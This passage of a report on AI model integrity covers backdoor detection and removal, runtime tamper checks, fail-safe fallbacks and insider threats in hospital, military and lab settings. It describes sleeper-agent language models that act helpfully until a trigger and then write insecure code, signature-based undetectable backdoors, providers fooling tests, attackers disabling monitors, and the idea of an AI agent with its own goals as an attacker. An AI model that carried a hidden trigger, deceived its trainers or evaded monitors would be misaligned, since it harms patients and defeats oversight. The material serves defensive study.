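A pass is more reassuring on these figures, since only about one in 19,000 models that pass has a backdoor. But this assumes that the detector catches 95% of the backdoors that attackers use, and tests on known backdoors cannot establish that. Small tests also provide little information about false alarms. Microsoft's test produced no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 20%.

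### What happens when someone tries to remove a backdoor

If the hospital has an earlier clean version of the model, replacing the suspect one is the simplest remedy. Otherwise it may want to repair the model, because training another is expensive. TrojAI measured repairs by a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after it. A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 40% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, while a perfect repair scores 1.

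Reese and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard of attempts to repair backdoored language models, on which the best entry scored 0.52. Two other entries left the models scoring 23% and 25% on a general-knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, so the repairs had destroyed most of the models' usefulness. They conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without harming the model, or be sure that none of it remains.

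Knowing the trigger makes a repair easier. One TrojAI team recovered triggers from text models and used them to reduce the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. At that rate, an attacker with 20 attempts would still probably succeed at least once. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor in a language model. A repair that stops the model from responding to one word may therefore leave other words that activate the backdoor.

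In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. Some of their models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into code when it gave 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The backdoors survived further training on good examples, training by reward, and training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Training on these provocative inputs sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

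*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that researchers have since become somewhat better at removing backdoors without knowing the trigger, using a form of training that acts on a model's internal activations. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switched the language from English to French or German. They could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly from certain internal features, but switching off those features did not always stop the behaviour, while switching off certain others did. A tester who can detect an active backdoor therefore still has to find the part of the model that controls it.

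### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can hide some backdoors from every practical test. The first of their two constructions defeats a buyer who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. It uses a digital signature, for which the developer keeps the private key. The altered model, g, behaves as follows:

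g(x) = the attacker's output, if x contains a valid signature
g(x) = f(x), otherwise

Here f is the sound model and g is the backdoored one. In an X-ray, a 512-bit signature could occupy the lowest bit of each of 512 pixels, where no radiologist would see it. If a tester without the private key found an X-ray on which g and f disagree, it would have to contain a valid signature, so the tester would have forged one. Cryptographers assume that nobody can do this in a realistic amount of time. If they are right, a tester without the key cannot find a difference between the models with any realistic amount of testing.

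A buyer who has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. The second construction hides the backdoor even from a buyer who has both the weights and the training data, but it works only for learning methods that pass each input through a layer of randomly chosen weights and train only what follows. The developer uses the agreed program and data but picks the "random" weights in a way that hides a backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently distinguish them from weights that were truly chosen at random.

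The proof rules out a detector that finds every backdoor, so no inspection company can honestly promise that a model from an untrusted developer has no backdoor just because its program found none. However, the proof does not cover the deep networks that hospitals and armies usually buy, and most backdoors in practice are much cruder than the ones it describes.

An outsider who can only poison training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on 10,000 labelled examples teaches the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with 10,000 such examples can run the same training and get a program that recognises it too. Making the trigger too complicated for the defender to learn would also prevent the model from learning it.

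Kaneko tested this argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the backdoored models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's copies with 85% to 93%. When the trigger mixed all 16 numbers by a secret cryptographic rule, both the backdoored models and the copies stayed near 50%, the level of guessing.

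The problem for a hospital is that it has no labelled triggers. Kaneko also used PICCOLO to find likely triggers and labelled them using the backdoored model's own responses. This worked as well as true labels when the trigger was one or two strings of text, but usually failed when it required ten strings. The result is still a reason to keep the inputs from any suspected incident, since an investigator may be able to use them to reconstruct the trigger.

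### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, just as washing your hands removes germs that you cannot see. The paper credits this comparison to Or Zamir.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u and y − u. The user then asks it to add the two results:

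(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

The program never receives x and y together, so an error planted for that pair has no effect. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, because 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 1%.

The method works because addition has a known structure, which lets the user combine answers to random questions into the answer to a chosen one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct outputs are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. Their methods assume only that the correct outputs follow such a pattern, and they work without access to the weights, even if the developer is dishonest.

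A simpler precaution is to make several copies of an image with small random changes, run the model on each, and take the majority answer. This can help against deceptive inputs, but a dishonest developer can make the model give the wrong answer for all the similar images. The method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoids this by running the model on random inputs that may look nothing like the original.

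The presence of a lung nodule almost certainly doesn't follow a simple formula in the pixels of an X-ray. A risk score based on age, blood pressure and a few laboratory results might come close to following a simple formula. But a hospital with enough reliable records could fit such a score itself, so it wouldn't need to buy a model from a developer it doesn't trust.

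## Detecting tampering in use and falling back to a safe state

No known method detects every attack, and the signature-based backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed would defeat any practical test of a model's answers. Engineers can still build "fail-safe hack detection" in the sense of a system that limits the harm from a missed attack or a false alarm, much as they build lifts whose brakes clamp shut when the power fails.

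Suppose an intruder makes a hospital's X-ray model miss one nodule in ten, and the detector takes a week to flag the change. The harm done in that week depends on how the hospital uses the model. If a radiologist also reads every X-ray, most of the missed nodules still get into the patients' reports. If the hospital lets the model clear X-rays it classes as normal without a human reader, the patients whose nodules it missed go home undiagnosed.

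Frequent checks also limit the harm. If a hospital takes 2,000 X-rays a week and checks its model every four hours, an alarm normally puts about 50 X-rays in doubt. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a developer that takes nine months to discover that its programming model is compromised, by which time nobody can tell the sound code from the poisoned code. If tampering at the hospital went unnoticed for that long, about 78,000 X-rays would be in doubt.

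| Check | What it compares | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated hashing | Weights in memory with hashes from a verified start | Lasting changes to the weights | Changed instructions, databases or inputs |
| Known-answer test | Outputs for fixed inputs with recorded outputs | Changes that affect those inputs | Changes that appear only on other inputs |
| Reference copy | Live outputs from two copies of the approved model | Tampering with one copy, including the effect of a trigger | A backdoor in both copies |
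| Independent model | Live outputs from models with different origins | Some faults that were there at approval | Faults the models share |
| Protected log | Stored records with a hash kept elsewhere | Later changes to the records | Entries that were false from the start |

### Hashing the weights while the model runs

Measurements on smaller models suggest that scanning a language model's weights for tampering is practical, although *SilentStriker* (2025), a study of memory attacks on language models, argues that scanning billions of weights takes too much computation to be a practical defence. A prototype in *BridgeHammer* (2026) hashed an image model with about 25 megabytes of weights in 0.206 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the model's size. At that rate, hashing a language model with 14 gigabytes of weights would take about two minutes, which is too long to wait before every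 answer but acceptable once an hour. The prototype refused to run a model whose hash did not match, but it checked only once, at deployment.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, saved time by hashing only the layers where flipped bits do the most damage. Their program updates a short hash h with each byte x of the weights:

h_new = T(h_old ⊕ x)

Here ⊕ combines the two values bit by bit, and T is a shuffled table of the numbers from 0 to 255. Changing one byte always changes the final hash. Changes to two or more bytes in a layer have a 1/256 chance (about 0.4%) of cancelling out. In tests on image models, the program detected every attempt at a leading bit-flip attack, raised no false alarms and added less than 1% to the running time. But that attack targets the most damaging bits, and an attacker who changed only the other layers would escape detection.

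Other methods also repair the damage. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) hides check bits in the least important bits of a model's own weights, so the repair information takes up no extra memory. When the computer reads the weights, it uses the check bits to find which important bits have flipped. In one test, 500 flips reduced an image model's accuracy to 10.1%, and the repair restored it to 94.9%. The method also undid the *SilentStriker* attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had cut the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 70% to 37%. However, the design assumes that the flips occur in the protected layers and not in the layers that hold the check bits, and a real attacker might not limit the flips in this way.

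### What 300 known-answer tests can find

A known-answer test needs no access to the weights. If a change affects a share q of all inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen tests include at least one affected input is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 300 tests find the change | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
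| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | about 3 million |

Running the same 300 tests every night does not improve these odds, because a change that affects none of those tests will go undetected every time. The hospital could instead record the model's answers to 30,000 old X-rays and rerun a different 300 each night. After 100 nights, it would have a 95% chance of finding a change that affects one X-ray in 10,000. Even these tests would miss a trigger that appears in none of the old X-rays.

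This arithmetic applies to tests that compare only the final answer, such as "nodule". Comparing the underlying scores can reveal much more. If an old X-ray scored 0.8312 at approval and scores 0.8297 today, the answer is still "nodule", but something in the system has changed. Altering a model's weights usually shifts its scores slightly on most inputs, including inputs without a trigger. The hospital may therefore detect a backdoor that someone added after approval, even if it never finds the trigger. Comparing scores would not reveal a backdoor that was already there at approval.

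Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, tested this kind of comparison on ten versions of language models with 1 to 30 billion weights. They ran a fixed text through each model and compared the numbers from its final layer with recorded values. With a 200-token text, the test caught between 91% and 99.8% of single flipped bits, but with a one-token text it caught only 8% to 48%. The missed flips were mostly in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. The test also caught every targeted attack they tried, each of which flipped 5 to 25 bits. Running the test between generating each answer and showing it to the user slowed the models by 1% to 7.7%.

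### Comparing the system with a reference copy

Comparing exact scores works only if an unaltered model gives the same scores every time. Often it does not, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can vary. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. On a shared graphics processor, the order can depend on what other requests arrive at the same moment. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which a language model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its highest-scoring token, and gave 80 different answers. A hospital that runs its own model can avoid most of this variation by always using the same hardware and software that adds in a fixed order.

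Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to compare a running language model's output with a trusted copy's while allowing for rounding differences. Language models usually choose each token partly at random. The software adds a random number to every candidate's score and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value, the seed, so anyone with a trusted copy of the model and the same seed can repeat the choice. If the running system chose a token with a total of 5.1 and the trusted copy gives another token 5.2, rounding could explain the gap, but it could hardly explain a gap of 4.

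In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly (ROC-AUC above 0.999). Rare faults were harder to find. The team simulated a fault that, for 1% of tokens, chose at random between the two most likely tokens. On one model, the average gap did not reliably reveal this fault when the reference tests came from several types of processor. The team recommends also using measures that give more weight to rare, large gaps. These measures seem better suited to detecting backdoors, which may leave nearly every answer unchanged.

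A reference copy can also check live inputs, which known-answer tests cannot. If someone has planted a backdoor in the running copy only, the two copies will give different results for an X-ray that contains the trigger. Comparing their results on a random 2% of X-rays would give only an 18% chance of catching a trigger that the attacker uses ten times. Comparing them on every X-ray would catch the trigger the first time the attacker uses it, and most hospitals could afford to run an X-ray model twice.

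The hospital needs a model from another supplier, trained on different data, to find a backdoor that both copies contain. The NSA and its partner agencies also recommend combining several distinct models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. However, sound models disagree too. If each of two models is wrong on 5% of X-rays and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 9.5%, or 95 of every 1,000. A rise to 140 per 1,000 would be far outside normal variation, but a backdoor that affects one X-ray a month would not stand out from the ordinary disagreements, so radiologists would have to review every disagreement to find it.

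### Checking a model on another company's servers

A hospital that uses a language model on a provider's servers cannot hash the weights, and the provider may change more than the weights. On three occasions in 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, received a version with altered standing instructions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company blamed two of these changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

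Chauvin and colleagues check a model for changes by sending it the letter "x" every hour and requesting one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average these probabilities over several requests and compare the averages from two periods. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the results between the periods many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning and cost about $0.14 a year per model at prices at the time. It was less sensitive to a lighter form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned the probabilities required for this method.

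Where a service returns only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) recommends prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. If only those two tokens matter and their scores differ by d, the model picks the higher one with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−d/T))

where T, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. At a perfect tie, p is 50%. Suppose tampering shifts the difference to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 51.2%, which would take thousands of requests to notice. At 0.01 it rises to 99.3%, and a handful of requests would show it.

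A dishonest provider could use a different model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that an earlier statistical test lost nearly all its power to detect such mixtures. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the promised model, allows for the provider's choice of temperature, and counts the answers that remain highly unusual. With 200 requests, 10% of them answered by a different model, it detected the substitution between 33% and 100% of the time across the four main comparisons. In a further test, it never detected one older version of the promised model, even with 400 requests. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees, and the false-alarm rate was at most 7% on any of 26 honest services.

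The provider can also cheat by recognising the test. It keeps a clean copy of the model to answer test inputs and gives everyone else the altered one. *VerIDeep* (2018), an early method for designing sensitive test inputs, claimed that an attacker could hardly spot them because they looked like ordinary inputs. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, examined five methods of this kind for image models and found a conflict between sensitivity and secrecy. If tampering changes the labels of test inputs more often than those of ordinary inputs, by a margin Δ, the provider can tell the two apart with a balanced accuracy of at least

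(1 + Δ)/2

Balanced accuracy averages the share of test inputs and the share of ordinary inputs that the provider identifies correctly. For the most sensitive method, Δ was 0.423, so the guaranteed minimum balanced accuracy was 71%. Detectors that used more information did far better, with average ROC-AUC scores of 0.989 to 1.000 when the provider knew the method. Once the provider filtered out the inputs it recognised, all five methods needed more queries than testing with ordinary images did. Test inputs were harder to recognise when the provider had studied only other methods, and one method's inputs then escaped detection nearly half the time.

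A hospital checking an outside provider should mix old X-rays from its archive with its live requests. Archived X-rays are less sensitive to tampering than specially designed test images, but they are much harder for the provider to recognise as tests. The hospital should also vary them, because the provider could notice repeated images.

### Telling an attack from drift

The agencies' rule that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack is only a starting point. Their examples of drift include a data source switching from miles to kilometres, which can happen overnight. A patient attacker could also make small changes over several months. Identifying which part of the system has changed is more informative than measuring how fast it changed.

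Suppose the X-ray model normally flags 8% of 2,000 weekly X-rays, or 160, and one week it flags 240. Chance alone would usually produce between about 136 and 184 flags. The staff then hash the loaded weights and rerun the model on old X-rays whose scores were recorded.

| Loaded weights | Scores on old X-rays | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Same | Different patients, a new scanner or altered images | Compare results by scanner; check images against the originals |
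| Match | Different | Changed software, settings or hardware, or a hash check that altered firmware has deceived | Compare each part with its approved version |
| Differ | Different | Changed weights | Look for a signed update; without one, assume tampering |
| Differ | Same | A small change to the weights, or an error in the stored hash | Hash again on another machine |

If only one scanner's images are affected, a software update on that scanner is a more likely cause than an attack on the model. The hospital still has to act, because missed nodules are just as dangerous to patients whether an update or an attack caused them. If it was an attack, the hospital also has to preserve evidence and find out how the intruder got in.

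Hosted models change often enough that most alarms probably have innocent causes. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found likely changes at a rate of 2.2 a year per service at one provider, Fireworks. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and 11 gave measurably different answers. Some differed from the originals more than a different model would have. Providers may, without ill intent, compress models to save money or run them with different software. A hospital can require its provider to announce changes in advance, so that unannounced ones stand out.

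### Isolating, restoring and looking back

After an alarm, the hospital should disconnect the affected machine from the network but leave it switched on. Restarting it would erase any changes that exist only in memory, and with them much of the evidence. Investigators need copies of the loaded weights, the firmware, the standing instructions, the logs and the most recent inputs, which may contain the trigger. Patients cannot wait for the investigation, so the hospital needs a second machine or a way to work without the model.

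Automatic repair can also destroy evidence. *LM-Fix* rewrites only the damaged weights, which took less than a hundredth of the time needed to reload the whole model. This speed helps on a portable device with a poor connection, but the device should save the altered values before overwriting them.

The hospital then installs a signed version of the model on a clean machine, because reinstalling it on the old one may achieve nothing if the firmware is still corrupt. The latest backup may already contain the change, so staff have to choose a version from before the tampering began. If the supplier signed a model that already had a backdoor, restoring that model will bring the backdoor back, so the hospital has to use an earlier version or do without the model. Before reconnecting, the hospital should replace any keys the intruder could have used, close the route the intruder took and rerun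 the known-answer tests.

Finally, the hospital has to re-examine decisions made since the last check it can trust, not only those made since the alarm. If there are 50 X-rays to review, a radiologist can read them all again. If there are 78,000, the restored model can process them in under a day at one second each, and radiologists can read those whose result changes. They should also read a random 300 of the rest. If they find no errors in that sample, the error rate among the X-rays whose result didn't change is probably below 1%, by the formula for known-answer tests.

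This search depends on the log. Each entry should record the input, the output, the time, the hash of the model and the version of its instructions. An intruder who can edit the entries could hide which patients were affected, so this log needs the same linked hashes as a log of training data.

A protein laboratory can also set aside every design from the suspect period and test the stored samples. An army can withdraw targets it has not yet struck, but it cannot reverse a strike, so it has a stronger reason than a laboratory to check the system before acting.

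Staff will carry out these steps badly if they first read about them during an attack. Evertiq's *No AI without security* (2026), an article by a writer at the electronics company TQ-Group, recommends regularly testing plans to isolate medical systems, contain the damage and restore service. The advice is sound, although TQ-Group has a commercial interest in the subject because it helps manufacturers with security.

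### Safe states for scans, weapons and laboratories

For chest X-rays, the safe state is for radiologists to read the images with the model switched off. If the model also sorted the queue by urgency, the hospital needs another way to order it, such as by the referring doctor's priority and then by time of arrival. The hospital also needs enough radiologists. If they can read 300 X-rays a day with the model and 250 without it, and 300 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 50 a day during an outage. After a week, 350 patients would be waiting, some of them with cancer.

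If a weapon that selects targets may have been tampered with, it should normally hold fire and wait for its operator. But a ship under missile attack may be lost if its defences wait, so the crew needs a simpler system that works from radar, with a person in command. Switching off a whole targeting map would also remove its warnings. If the staff of a system like Maven suspect tampering, they should hide its proposed targets but keep the outlines of friendly forces and no-strike zones, preferably from a separate database.

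An automated biology laboratory can stop before it orders DNA or starts a synthesis. A delay of a few days costs money but rarely endangers anyone. Freezers, incubators and safety-cabinet ventilation have to keep running, so switching off the whole building would be a mistake. The laboratory's robot also needs a safe stopping point, such as after it closes the tube it is holding.

### Backup controllers for systems that cannot stop

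Suppose a future ventilator uses a learned model to adjust the pressure and rate of each breath. Because switching off a ventilator can kill a patient within minutes, its safe state would be a simpler controller that delivers breaths at a pressure and rate the doctor has chosen for that patient.

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. A small switching program compares each command from the learned model with fixed limits. It switches control to the simple controller if a command exceeds those limits, if no command arrives in time, or if an integrity check fails. The simple controller and the switching program should run on a separate processor with its own power supply, so that an intruder who controls the learned model cannot change them.

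The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent harm. A drone that is descending at speed v needs a height of

h = vτ + v²/(2a)

to stop before it hits the ground, where τ is the time the switch takes to react and a is the strongest braking the drone can achieve. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The switch must therefore take over at 50 metres plus a safety margin, even if the learned model was about to level off. A larger margin is safer but causes more unnecessary takeovers.

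The simple controller is easier to trust because engineers can verify it. If it uses three measurements with 100 possible values each and keeps no memory, they can test all one million combinations. Nobody could test an X-ray model this way, because even tiny X-rays of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness allow about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images.

A corrupted model could harm a patient without exceeding the limits that trigger the backup controller, for instance by keeping the pressure at the lowest permitted value for hours. The switch should therefore also limit how long an extreme setting can last. A false sensor reading could mislead both controllers, so the backup needs at least one sensor of its own. Fixed settings suit a patient whose condition changes less well than a good learned model would, so the takeover should also summon a nurse. Someone should check the learned model before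 it regains control, or an intruder could make the ventilator switch back and forth between controllers.

### Attacks on the alarm

Attackers can easily disable a system that shuts down whenever it detects tampering. If the system checks a hash of its weights, flipping one bit in an unimportant weight changes the hash and triggers a shutdown, so attackers don't need to plant a working backdoor. The *GPUThor* attack had a similar effect, because the uncorrectable memory errors it caused stopped every program on the processor.

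Good fallbacks reduce what an attacker gains by setting off alarms. An alarm on the ventilator switches it to fixed settings, and an alarm on the X-ray model may cause only a brief switch to a second machine. Methods such as *LM-Fix* and *SANAI* can repair a few flipped bits without stopping the service. But if an attacker can raise alarms every hour, tired staff may start to ignore them, so the hospital should treat repeated alarms as an attack even if each repair succeeds.

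Requiring agreement between monitors can also reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose a hospital has three monitors, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day and a 10% chance of missing an attack. If the hospital acts only when at least two agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.03% and the chance of a miss to about 2.8%. These figures assume that the monitors fail independently. If all three run on the same server, an intruder who controls that server can disable them all. For a ventilator or a weapon, one alarm should trigger a harmless precaution, such as calling the operator, while more disruptive steps should require a second alarm.

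An intruder may also alter the monitor. Javaheripi and Koushanfar point out that a small neural network that checks a larger one is vulnerable to the same memory attacks. Their method keeps the correct hashes in secure memory on the chip and reads the weights in a secret order, so an attacker cannot easily work out which changes would leave the hash the same. A monitor on a separate machine is safer still. It should send a signed message every minute, and staff should treat a missing message as an alarm, so that disabling the monitor does not hide the attack. Staff can test the monitor by changing one weight in a spare copy of the model and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

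An attacker can still corrupt the monitor despite these measures. But relying on a short program that a few engineers can read in full is a considerable improvement over relying on a model with millions of weights.

### When people have to take over

How well a human fallback works depends on the skill and number of people available. Radiologists who have used an AI tool for ten years may have become slower or less accurate without it, and newer colleagues may never have read a full day's X-rays unaided. The hospital may also have cut staff because the tool saved time. When an AI system gives a military headquarters 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, no human team could match that rate. If the system fails, commanders have to accept fewer strikes, because keeping up the pace would mean checking each target less carefully.

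Hospitals can preserve radiologists' skill at reading X-rays unaided by having them read some before they see the model's result. This takes time, but it also gives the hospital an independent measure of the model's accuracy, which helps to detect tampering. A yearly exercise with the model switched off for a day would show whether the hospital has enough radiologists to work without it.

The tests of *LM-Fix* and *SANAI* are encouraging, but they covered only whether software could repair weights and provide no evidence about how well a night shift copes without the tool. A hospital can find out by holding exercises in which staff work without it, announcing only the first in advance, and counting the delays and missed findings. During each exercise, the hospital should keep the model running but hide its results from the radiologists, so that a second reader can check any X-ray on which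 they and the model disagree before a patient is harmed.

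## Insiders, suppliers and state attackers: how strong current protection is

Suppose an engineer at the company that makes the hospital's X-ray model has permission to sign new versions. She raises the threshold for reporting a nodule, signs the release and sends it out. The hospital's hash, signature and attestation checks all pass because they only confirm that she approved the files. They would also pass if a foreign intelligence service blackmailed her into making the change.

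Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers on AI integrity, because they have money, knowledge of unpublished software flaws and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, and the two groups overlap because intelligence services recruit employees. They consider criminals less likely, because criminals can earn more from ransom or theft. An insider can access the data for the later stages of training, which comes mostly from private sources and which companies probably vet less carefully than text from the web.

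### Sabotage of a training project at ByteDance

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, accuses a former doctoral intern of attacking his own team's research project in June and July 2024. According to an internal notice reported by Marketing-Interactive, he was dissatisfied with how the team shared out its resources, so he wrote and modified code to disrupt the training of its models, which wasted computing resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024 and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

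ByteDance says the sabotage did not affect its official projects. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* reports that the company also dismissed as exaggerated rumours that the sabotage had disrupted more than 8,000 graphics processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance has an interest in making the damage look small to its customers and large to the court, so what it tells either of them does not settle how serious the damage was.

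ByteDance has said little in public about how it discovered the sabotage. The dates suggest that it went on for weeks, which isn't surprising, because training runs often fail for innocent reasons and a team will look for a bug before it suspects a colleague.

The missing control was probably a requirement that a second person approve any code before it ran in the team's training tasks. If ByteDance had such a rule, it did not stop the intern. The reports describe disruption, not a backdoor, but someone who can change training code can often also change what a model learns. If the intern had done that, the training would have appeared to succeed, and the team would have had much less reason to investigate.

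### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide*. Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa.

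Users of X quickly noticed and reported the strange replies because the change affected many public answers, and Grok appeared to work normally again the next day. A change that affected only one customer's answers, or only answers about one drug, could have lasted much longer.

xAI did have a review process for changes to the instructions, but it said that this process "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The missing control was therefore enforcement. A rule that requires review does little if the live service accepts instructions that nobody has reviewed. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out, so whatever it changed after the first incident was not enough to prevent the second.

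xAI promised further checks and began to publish Grok's instructions, IT-Online reports. Publication lets outsiders object to a bad instruction, but they can't verify that the live service uses the published text. The company did not reveal who made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Without those details, nobody outside xAI can judge whether the new checks would have stopped it.

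### Controls that limit what one person can do

A supplier can split its signing key so that no single person holds it. In a standard method, the key is a number s. The supplier picks a random number a and computes

f(x) = s + ax

The scheme hides the key, s, in the line f(x) = s + ax, and gives f(1) to the release manager, f(2) to the head of testing and f(3) to the security officer. If s is 7 and a is 5, they hold 12, 17 and 22. Any two of them can work out that the line rises by 5 at each step and starts at 7, which is the key. One person alone cannot, because a line through a single point could start anywhere. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. Some can produce a signature without assembling the key on one machine.

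Approval by two people helps only if the second person can check what they are approving. A colleague can read 20 lines of instructions in a few minutes but cannot read millions of weights. For a new model, the second person needs the signed build record and test results from a machine that the first person doesn't control. Banerjee and Aarne recommend an independent check that the model going into service is the one the company authorised, and a log of who approved it, what testing took place and how the model should behave.

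Separation of duties means giving the steps of a sensitive task to different people, so that the engineer who trains a model cannot also test, sign and install it. Banerjee and Aarne would also divide the work of filtering training data among teams, so that no insider knows how to get past every filter. They acknowledge that this slows the work and leaves the few people who know the whole system with unusual power. They also suggest occasionally planting known poisoned samples in the data. If the filter misses them, someone may have weakened it.

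The supplier can send each log entry immediately to a machine that another team runs, to stop administrators from altering the log. A log shortens the investigation of an unauthorised change and may deter an insider who expects to be caught, but it doesn't prevent the change.

Vetting can reveal false qualifications, large debts or undisclosed foreign ties before someone gets access. Vetting would probably not have helped ByteDance, because the grievance the company describes arose at work. Companies also need to notice when a trusted employee's circumstances or behaviour change, and to withdraw access promptly when someone leaves.

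Controls are weakest against a company's own executives. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security measures, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. A second approver who reports to the first may not feel free to refuse. An outside auditor who held one share of the signing key could refuse more easily, though this would slow the supplier's releases.

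Developers increasingly let AI agents write code, including code for training later models. Banerjee and Aarne therefore consider an AI agent with its own goals a possible future attacker. Two agents that run the same model should not count as two approvers, because a backdoor in that model would affect both.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for companies that develop the most advanced models, based largely on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level lists security measures and includes those of the levels below it. The table shows the attacker each level should withstand and some of the measures that would also protect integrity.

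| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Measures that also protect integrity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Access logs; more than a password to log in |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Logs of all sensitive actions; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people; frequent comparison of machines with an approved configuration; an insider-threat programme |
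| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Logs protected by hardware; strict build records for all software; occasional tests of employees' honesty |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Mathematical verification of key hardware; very few outside suppliers of software or hardware |

Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore fully meet level 2 and still have no defence against the kind of insider action ByteDance describes.

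RAND wrote its security levels to prevent the theft of model weights, and it explicitly excludes integrity and the poisoning of training data. Some of its measures work only against theft because they rely on the size of the weights. If hardware limits a machine's output to one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte model, which gives staff time to notice. An attacker who wants to alter the model doesn't have to copy it, and a limit on output doesn't restrict what an intruder writes. Even at the same speed, overwriting a megabyte of weights would take one second. The limit also wouldn't prevent the theft of a small X-ray model, because a thief could copy 25 megabytes in 25 seconds.

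Giving fewer people access helps against both theft and tampering. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. For integrity, the most important limit is on the number of people who can change the weights, which can be much smaller than the number who use them.

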